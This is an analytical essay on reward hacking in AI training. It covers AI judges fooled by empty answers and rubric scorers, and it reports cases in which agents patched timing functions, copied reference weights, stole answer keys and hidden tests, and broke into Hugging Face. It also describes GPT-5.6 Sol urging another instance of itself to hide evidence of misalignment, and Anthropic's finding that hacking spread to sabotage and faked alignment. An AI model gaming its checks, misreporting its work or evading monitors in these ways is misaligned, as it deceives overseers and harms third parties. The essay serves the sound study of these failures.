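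Zhao and colleagues fixed this weakness with a simple change to the training data. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted the empty answers 0.1% of the time and still agreed with people, with a kappa of 0.90. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had labelled the ordinary examples, so the small judge learned mostly from a model that the empty answers fooled. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped, cutting the large judge's error rate on a set of school arithmetic problems from 88% to zero. Asking a judge to reason first and then taking the majority of five verdicts did not help reliably, and it raised an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge's average error rate from 13% to 40%.

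Neither repair used a more capable judge, which is evidence against reading Dearnaley's second premise as a rule about general ability. But ten fixed inputs are an easier test than a long training run, which would keep producing new inputs.

A flaw in the judge also matters only if the policy comes across it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, estimated how often a starting policy produced each of 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer, and multiplied that by the rate at which a given judge accepted it. They recorded the products before training. In 12 of their main runs the policy learned to exploit its judge, and in all 12 the first kind of answer to spread was the one with the highest product. The kind with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six. One would expect this from the policy gradient.

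The study included two closely related judges that were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on ordinary answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run, because the more accurate judge happened to accept more of the policies' tricks. The smallest judge, which had 0.5 billion parameters (a third as many as the policy), accepted almost none of the tricks, and no policy exploited it.

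However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks by fine-tuning the original policy on data that contained them, because only 19 of its roughly 175,000 answers fell into any of the 14 categories. Runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. The experiments can therefore be used to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first once it has some tendency towards several, but not how often a small policy would find one on its own. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where honest attempts are seldom rewarded. An accepted trick is therefore often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training strongly reinforces it.

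### Judges that mark against a rubric

For questions without a reference answer, developers now often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. They measured the judge's mistakes separately from the rubric's omissions, which makes the study the most informative of the recent ones.

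The researchers ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the reward. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and counted how many all three panel members judged unmet.

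| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new credits were, in the panel's view, for things the answers did not contain. Many of these credits were for criteria that asked for two things when the answer supplied one. In other cases the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain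 by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

The weak judge's scores never indicated when to stop training, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers with the rubric hidden. While the policy was learning to meet the rubric's criteria, the probability with the rubric hidden rose towards the probability with it in view. In every run, the hidden-rubric probability peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

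A stronger judge did not help with qualities that the rubric left out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when it compared the answers without one. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained about one point for completeness but lost almost one for factual correctness, more than one for relevance and nearly three for conciseness.

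Over 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and under 9% was for being correct or free of some fault. A rubric author can list what a good medical answer should mention far more easily than all the ways it could be bloated or subtly false. The policy's answers became longer and made more claims, including more wrong ones. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their panel consists of language models, which may share faults with the judges they are checking.

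The better judge still roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science. Changing the reward without changing the judge can also help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so the policy never trains against one fixed target for long. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best, as measured by a stronger judge on questions from outside the training domain.

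### DeepSeek's choice of scorer

*DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained it without a neural reward model, saying that such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training and that retraining a reward model takes extra computing and complicates the process. Instead, programs scored the model's maths answers and code. These checks also have loopholes, and Dearnaley's argument applies to them too, but a policy can't use persuasive writing to get a wrong number past a check that matches answers.

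DeepSeek did not apply this policy when training the finished R1 model to handle requests that no program can check. For those, it used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek reported in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 that it used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

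DeepSeek's later models depend more on learned scorers. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, keeps program checks for reasoning tasks but uses an AI judge with a separate rubric for each prompt for general tasks. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, writes mathematical proofs, for which a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. DeepSeek trained a language model to grade the proofs and used its grades as the reward. As the prover improved, DeepSeek used more computing to check difficult new proofs and retrained the grader on the results. The R1 report's objection was therefore to a fixed neural scorer under long training, at a time when checks that were more reliable and took less computing were available for the tasks DeepSeek cared about most.

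### Errors that a more capable scorer would keep

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true score plus a bias plus random noise, and treats reward hacking as growth in the bias during training. When a scorer learns from people, its error on an output x splits further:

r(x) − t(x) = [r(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − t(x)]

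Here r(x) is the score the scorer gives, t(x) is the true score, and h(x) is the score a perfect predictor of the human raters would give. A more capable scorer, or one with more data, can shrink the first bracket. The second bracket is the raters' own error, which a scorer that predicts them perfectly would still reproduce in full.

The summarisation reward model's tendency to under-reward shorter versions belongs in the first bracket, since people judged the same edits more accurately than it did. So does the acceptance of empty answers, which no human grader would have marked correct. Most of the length bias that Singhal and colleagues found on their human-rated set also belongs there. A better reward model could in principle reduce that bias, but only to the raters' own slight preference for longer answers.

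An OpenAI project that preceded the one by Stiennon and colleagues is a clear case of the second bracket. Its labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the policy learned to copy, and the researchers thought the results fairly poor. Even a perfect model of those labellers would have rewarded copying. For the next project, the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement, until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

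The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o is probably the same kind of case as the copied summaries. If users tend to approve of agreement, a scorer that predicts their clicks more accurately will reward agreement more consistently. A rubric with no penalty for padding has a similar effect, even when every label is correct under the rubric. In that case h(x) is the score under a perfectly applied rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that better marking fixed only part of the problem.

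The two kinds of error call for different checks. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples, its gains in score from that model no longer carried over to the other. This check catches mistakes peculiar to one reward model. It cannot catch a preference for flattery present in both halves of the data, because both reward models will have learned it. Only people outside the labelling process noticed such errors in the cases here: the researchers who read the copied summaries, and the OpenAI testers who thought the new model felt off.

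Dearnaley's second premise requires a rater much smarter than the learner. For errors in the second bracket, that rater would have to depart from the human judgements it was trained on, but only where those judgements were wrong. An AI judge with broad knowledge might do this, since it has read a great deal about why flattery is bad advice. Its developer would then need some way other than agreement with the human raters to tell when the judge was right to overrule them.

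## Cases in which tests and environments were exploited

Reward models and AI judges fail when they misjudge an answer. A program that checks answers usually does exactly what its author wrote, so it fails for other reasons. The author may have made it check the wrong thing, or the policy may be able to access the program, its inputs or its stored answers. A developer can't detect either problem by comparing the scorer's size with the policy's.

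OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which the reward measured the wrong thing. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximize points, assuming the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

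The game counted the points correctly. As in the median example, the solution was a better measure, not a more intelligent scorer. A simple program that tracked progress round the course would have given no reward for staying in the lagoon. Among other remedies, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race. Dearnaley gives similar advice for language models.

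### Agents that can reach the scorer

Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which could only steer a boat, a language model working as an agent can run commands and edit files, sometimes on the same machine as the program that scores it. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of frontier AI systems, encountered this situation when it evaluated OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in April 2025.

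According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR detected attempted reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts, though the rate varied widely between tasks. One task was to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function, for example by patching the timing function calls so that they recorded a minimal running time. METR scored successful hacks as zero.

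METR's fuller report of June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a small collection of machine learning research tasks that includes the graphics chip task, the rate was 30.4%. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents there can see the whole scoring function. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer.

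On another RE-Bench task, a hack scores better than an honest solution. The agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, and lower is better. A solution is valid only if the absolute differences between its weights and the corresponding weights of a reference model add up to less than 5.3. An honest solution still has to do the training, and small numerical changes along the way usually move its weights slightly off the reference. Copying the reference model takes almost no time and gives a difference of exactly zero, so it does better on both measures, even though the scorer computes both accurately.

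METR found hacking in nearly every o3 run on this task. It also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI), reprints METR's results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
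| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Some of these differences may be chance, but no wording brought the rate below 70%.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week replication on the fine-tuning task. o3 hacked in all 10 of the initial runs. Adding a sentence that forbade copying the reference model didn't help, and neither did rewriting the entire prompt with the same prohibition. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the hacks to 3 runs out of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 3 times in 1,000, but the author had already tried other wordings, which weakens this evidence. When the author presented the job as an ordinary request from a colleague, o3 went back to hacking. The author used an AI judge to identify hacks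 and had checked it on only a few examples.

These results complicate Millidge's view that reward hacking is a fault in the specification. The replication's prompt forbade copying, but the scorer did not include that rule. The agent therefore had two descriptions of the task and mostly followed the one that determined its score. Millidge could reply that the reward, not the prompt, is the specification for a model trained by reinforcement learning. If so, a developer cannot fix a faulty scorer by explaining the task better in the prompt. In this case, the developer could have fixed the problem by keeping the reference weights where the agent could not copy them, which requires no intelligence in the scorer.

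METR takes a harsher view of the models in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), attributing the hacking to misalignment because the systems know that the cheating goes against what users intend and cheat anyway. Its evidence came from monitoring the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. In the median example, by contrast, training rewarded a faulty function without any reasoning about the tests.

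Tests can also accept inadequate code when the agent doesn't exploit them. METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks from its study of experienced open-source developers. The agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. Reinforcement learning on those test cases would have given most of that code full reward.

### Answers that the agent can look up

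A developer can hide the tests from the agent, but then has to keep them hidden. Rogero reports that in METR's work from February and March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its runs on tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode. It attempted various elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric from the testing software.

Anthropic documented 18 runs in which Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a public set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In each of these runs, the model tried to recover the answer key, which is encoded to keep it from circulating, and it succeeded in two.

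Cursor, which makes a code editor, found a much higher rate on SWE-bench Pro, which tests agents on problems from existing software projects. It had another model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. Running the tests can't reveal this, because a copied repair and an original one may be the same code. It isn't clear that copying is wrong, since a programmer who finds an existing repair has done the job. But a developer who rewards the agent for passing such tests may be training it to search for solutions when the purpose was to make it better at writing them.

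Alibaba's Qwen team tried restricting what agents could do on GitHub, but the agents attempted to get round the block with other commands. Rogero treats this as part of a pattern in which agents escalate when developers block one way of cheating. The policy gradient is a less dramatic explanation for escalation over a training run. Once a block removes the reward for one exploit, training strengthens whichever remaining behaviour scores best, and on a hard task that may be another exploit. It less easily explains why an agent changes tactics within a single attempt, which looks more like ordinary problem-solving directed at the wrong problem.

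### How cheating changed the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure of an agent's ability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed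 the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how the results can spread so far. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours. Without cheating, it solves 8 and fails 4, and it cheats on the other 8. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, the model's success rate is 40%, and its time horizon is probably below 12 hours. If METR counts them as successes, the rate is 80%, and if it discards them, the rate is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Both of these rates put the horizon above 12 hours, by an amount that depends on the results for longer tasks. For Sol, discarding the cheating attempts left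 no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test.

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate what Sol could have done honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

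METR could recalculate its results because it had examined the attempts for cheating. In a training run, that examination has to be part of the scoring, before the weights are updated. Otherwise, the update treats each undetected cheat as a success, as the calculation that produced 270 hours did.

The evaluation was not fully independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

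### The attack on Hugging Face

Rogero reports that a few weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, while working on a test. The agents coordinated their cyberattacks and also attacked several other victims.

Before that, the agents had exploited an internal OpenAI software management system for more than two months, according to Rogero's summary of an account that Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton gave at a security conference. They used it first to pass messages and coordinate, and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It then revoked the agents' administrator access, patched the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, the agents found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet.

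According to Rogero, the agents were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. He treats the attack as the extreme case of the escalation that the Qwen team saw on GitHub. Agents that can't find leaked answers on the web may look for a test's source code, then for copies on other sites. In this case, they went on to break into systems. Hugging Face hosts benchmarks, so it was a plausible place to look for material about a test.

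A better judge of the agents' final answers would not have solved this problem, because a scorer that is given only a submission gives it the same mark whether or not the agent broke into another company's systems along the way. To penalize the break-in, the scorer would need a record of the agent's actions that the agent could not alter. Providing one depends more on how engineers build the environment than on how intelligent the scorer is. More intelligent agents make this engineering harder, however, because they can find flaws that the engineers overlooked. Dearnaley's concern about the gap in ability therefore still applies, but here the gap is between the policy and the whole system around it, including the people who maintain it.

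Rogero argues that OpenAI reinforced cooperative exploit-seeking by training the models while they were successfully hacking its systems. This is likely if the exploits raised the models' scores, but Rogero infers it from how training works, not from a comparison with models trained without access to the exploits.

### What a model learns when hacking pays

A policy rewarded for a hack might learn only that hack, or something broader. Turner expected reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour that led to reward without creating an interest in reward itself, but he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, later studied such a model. According to Rogero, they fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, to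 see what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed.

An agent that has learned to work out and satisfy the grader's preferences can apply this to new tasks, unlike a trick such as altering a timer, which works only where there is a timer. This tendency would also explain why the disqualification warning worked on o3 when a plain prohibition did not, since the warning gave o3 new information about how its work would be marked. Turner's theory could accommodate the result, but o3 here looks much more like an agent that pursues reward than like his example of an agent that keeps putting rubbish in the bin.

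MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested for wider effects of reward hacking in a three-stage experiment, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

1. They took a pretrained model and gave it knowledge of ways to hack programming tests, either by training it further on synthetic documents that described them or by putting the information in the prompt.
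2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own production training, choosing ones that they knew to be vulnerable to these hacks.
3. They tested it for misconduct that the training had never rewarded, such as deception, cooperation with malicious users and sabotage.

The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected, and its scores on the tests of misconduct rose sharply at about the same point in training. When the researchers asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, about half its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. In another test, they asked it, as a coding agent on a safety research project, to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

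Ordinary safety training, using RLHF with chat-style prompts, then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

Anthropic also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which leaves the scorer unchanged and tells the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to hack in nearly every case, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The likely explanation is that pretraining text often shows people who cheat also lying and sabotaging, so rewarding a model for cheating against instructions makes it more likely to lie and sabotage too. When the prompt permits the hack, the model is following instructions, so the hack doesn't carry that association.

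This result strengthens Dearnaley's case that a scorer's mistakes are dangerous, because errors in marking code led to sabotage in situations with no such scorer. But it also weakens the claim that safety requires a much more capable scorer. The scorer made the same mistakes with and without the inoculation prompt, and the policy exploited them at about the same rate, yet the resulting models behaved very differently. Part of the harm therefore depends on how the policy interprets the reward.

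The study does not estimate how often ordinary training causes such effects. The researchers supplied the hacks and selected environments where they would work, much as Lyu and colleagues had to plant tricks before their policies would exploit a judge. Inoculation prompting also leaves the hacking itself in place, which is a problem for anyone who wants working code. Rogero adds that later research has found gaps in the method. One example is *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) by Dubiński and colleagues, which describes how common interventions can hide the misconduct until something in the context triggers it. The Anthropic team recommends using the method alongside other protections.

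A rewarded habit can also spread from one model to the next. Several ChatGPT models mentioned goblins unusually often, and OpenAI traced this to a reward model it had built for a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model gave higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI used outputs from models trained with it to fine-tune new models, which picked up the same habit.

Rogero thinks reward hacking can occur without reinforcement learning. His example is a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who used supervised training to teach a neural network to identify pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition, because no scorer overrated a bad answer. The shortcut predicted the right label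 in the training examples and failed when the hospitals changed. Dearnaley's claim for supervised training covers only situations like those in the examples, so the study doesn't refute it. But a developer who relies on curated examples needs to know which features of them a model has learned to use.

### Cheating in ordinary use and across models

Some of the same behaviour appears when people use coding agents at work, where they do not usually run a hidden test on each answer. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, examined transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that lied about succeeding or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, it found high rates of both in one collection of transcripts, with flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2%. This fits Anthropic's finding that hacking can carry over to other settings. But the transcripts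 cannot show whether rewarded hacking in training caused the behaviour, since a model may also have learned from human text to exaggerate its success.

Findings differ on whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how readily models exploit test cases, found the same pattern except among Anthropic's Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026), which covers long coding projects, found that more capable models hacked less. These studies used different tasks, and task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Rogero reports that models which do not hack the standard version of a task may start to do so when the task gets harder. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited an AI judge only on problems they could seldom solve honestly. A strong model may therefore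 look honest on an easy benchmark because it can pass without cheating.

Rogero's sources generally agree that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces hacking. Developers can also use a second model to monitor the agent's chain of thought. This works fairly well for now because agents often state there what they are doing. In one benchmark of agents with access to tools, the reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes. But if the developer lowers the reward whenever the monitor finds such reasoning, the monitor becomes part of the scorer. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this training can produce a model that still hacks but obscures its reasoning.

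METR took some comfort from how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was. Sol cheated and concealed misconduct, and in incidents that OpenAI reported, it tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR also credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. If future models show far less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to evade detection. METR does not think outside evaluators can determine whether this has happened by testing a model before release, since they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

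## How much optimisation a flawed score can bear

Some of the scorers in these cases worked well until training optimised too hard against them. Light training against Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, for example, improved summaries, but heavy training made them worse. A developer who can't build a perfect scorer therefore needs to know how far to optimise against an imperfect one. Theorists have given very different answers, mostly because they assume different kinds of error in the scorer.

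### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can cause this:

- In the regressional form, the proxy equals the true value plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy score also selects for lucky noise.
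- In the extremal form, selection leads to unusual cases in which the ordinary relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds.
- In the causal form, someone changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, as a teacher does by altering the marks on a test.
- In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals takes advantage of the fact that someone relies on the proxy.

These mechanisms often occur together. o3's tampering with the timer was a causal case, because it lowered the recorded time without making the program faster. The adversarial form describes a trained policy only if the policy has goals of its own.

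### Independent noise

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that true values and errors both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that selecting on the proxy then delivers a fixed share of the apparent gain:

expected true gain = proxy gain × var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

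Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true value. With best-of-100 sampling, the output the scorer picks is then about 3.5 standard deviations of the true value above average on the proxy, and 1.8 above average in true value. With best-of-10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7.

The shortfall grows from 1.8 points to 2.7 as selection gets stricter, but the true value keeps rising. Even if the errors have four times the variance of the true value, a fifth of the apparent gain is real, and the developer should still pick the output with the highest score. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that nobody can avoid this effect, because it applies to every inexact measure. It makes a weak scorer inefficient but not dangerous, so Dearnaley's second premise, that a safe rater must be much smarter than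 the learner, depends on the scorer having some worse kind of error.

Real scorers have worse errors than independent normal noise. Gao and colleagues note that such noise would make the true score rise steadily with the proxy score, but in their experiments the true score eventually fell.

One possible reason is the extremal form, of which Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the scorer has learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and selection moves outputs to where the line and the curve diverge. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds the speed that a gauge can measure accurately. A scorer with more capacity can fit the curve better, but it can't learn a new relationship without some information from the region where that relationship holds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)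 reports the same problem in current systems when strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues looked for proxies that a developer could optimise without that risk. They call a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score.

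In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers the two rooms. Suppose instead that the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. This proxy is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower one.

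This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it always cleans only the attic, the proxy and true scores are both 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, the proxy score is 0.9 and the true score is 1.9, so the proxy favours the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The same holds when considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still distinguishes some policies from others. A language model is closer to the first case than to the finite one,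 because it draws its tokens at random and training can change their probabilities by tiny amounts.

The definition of "hackable" is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies the wrong way round, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. It also counts if it undervalues some excellent policy that training would never find. Their example is an agent that is learning to wash dishes and is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

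The theorem applies to scorers of any ability, so even a scorer far more intelligent than the policy is hackable if it ranks one pair of policies wrongly. If safety required an unhackable proxy, Dearnaley's much smarter rater would almost certainly fail too. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict the set of policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or use methods that don't optimise a reward.

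### Rare but enormous errors

Developers usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this safeguard can fail if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. A normal distribution is light-tailed because its extreme values become rare much faster.

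Suppose the scorer's errors have a heavy tail: for any large t, it overrates one output in t³ by more than t points. It therefore overrates one output in a billion by more than 1,000 points. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy score by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15 nats.

A policy can gain the same 10 points with even less divergence by exploiting a bigger error. The scorer overrates one output in 10¹⁸ by more than a million points, and the policy needs to produce such outputs only once in 100,000 replies, which gives a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. In both cases, nearly all of the policy's replies are as good or bad as before training.

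Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true value is light-tailed, that policy's average true value stays close to the starting policy's. They call this lack of improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". The exponential reweighting formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails when the proxy is heavy-tailed, because its normalising constant is infinite.

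If the error is normally distributed, by contrast, a policy must move at least 50 nats from its starting point to raise its average error by 10 standard deviations, so the penalty discourages it. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the policy's true value rises without limit as the developer weakens the penalty.

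They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal on random text, as did the larger model's on 16,000 chatbot-generated sequences. The larger model's results on random text were less clear, so they searched directly for sequences that it overrated. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from a standard chatbot and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. They could not search every possible sequence, but they found none that would allow a large gain in reward for a small change in the policy, as in the heavy-tailed example.

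Training can reinforce such rare errors only if the policy produces them, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might not find the policies in their theorem. Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This works poorly when the true value has extremes, as with a stock-trading agent, because a capped reward would be the same for a large loss and a ruinous one.

Light tails are not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The scorer makes no error on outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to the rest. Its average error is zero at every level of quality. Yet as the developer raises the score threshold, nearly all the outputs that pass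 are middling ones with large positive errors, because these are far more common than outputs whose true value is above the threshold. The average true value of the outputs that pass levels off near one standard deviation above the mean.

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence between the error and the true value probably explains why experimenters see overoptimisation with reward models that appear light-tailed. A developer therefore needs to know which outputs the scorer misjudges as well as how large its errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the outcome depends on the tails of the goal and the error. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

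### Why the true score can fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall geometrically, using the limits of what a policy can do. Their explanation does not need noise.

Suppose a chatbot's reply can contain at most 11 sentences, each stating a fact or reassuring the user. A fact is worth 3 points to the user and a reassurance 1, but the scorer gives 1 point for a fact and 2 for a reassurance. If the reply starts with one of each, the steepest way to raise the proxy score is to add two reassurances for every fact. Once the reply is full, the chatbot can raise the proxy score only by replacing facts with reassurances.

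| Contents of the reply | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fact, 1 reassurance | 3 | 4 |
| 4 facts, 7 reassurances | 18 | 19 |
| 0 facts, 11 reassurances | 22 | 11 |

The scorer undervalued facts from the start. It never changed, and the later replies were not unusual inputs for it. Undervaluing facts did no harm while a reply had room for both kinds of sentence, but it mattered once adding factual sentences meant leaving out the other kind.

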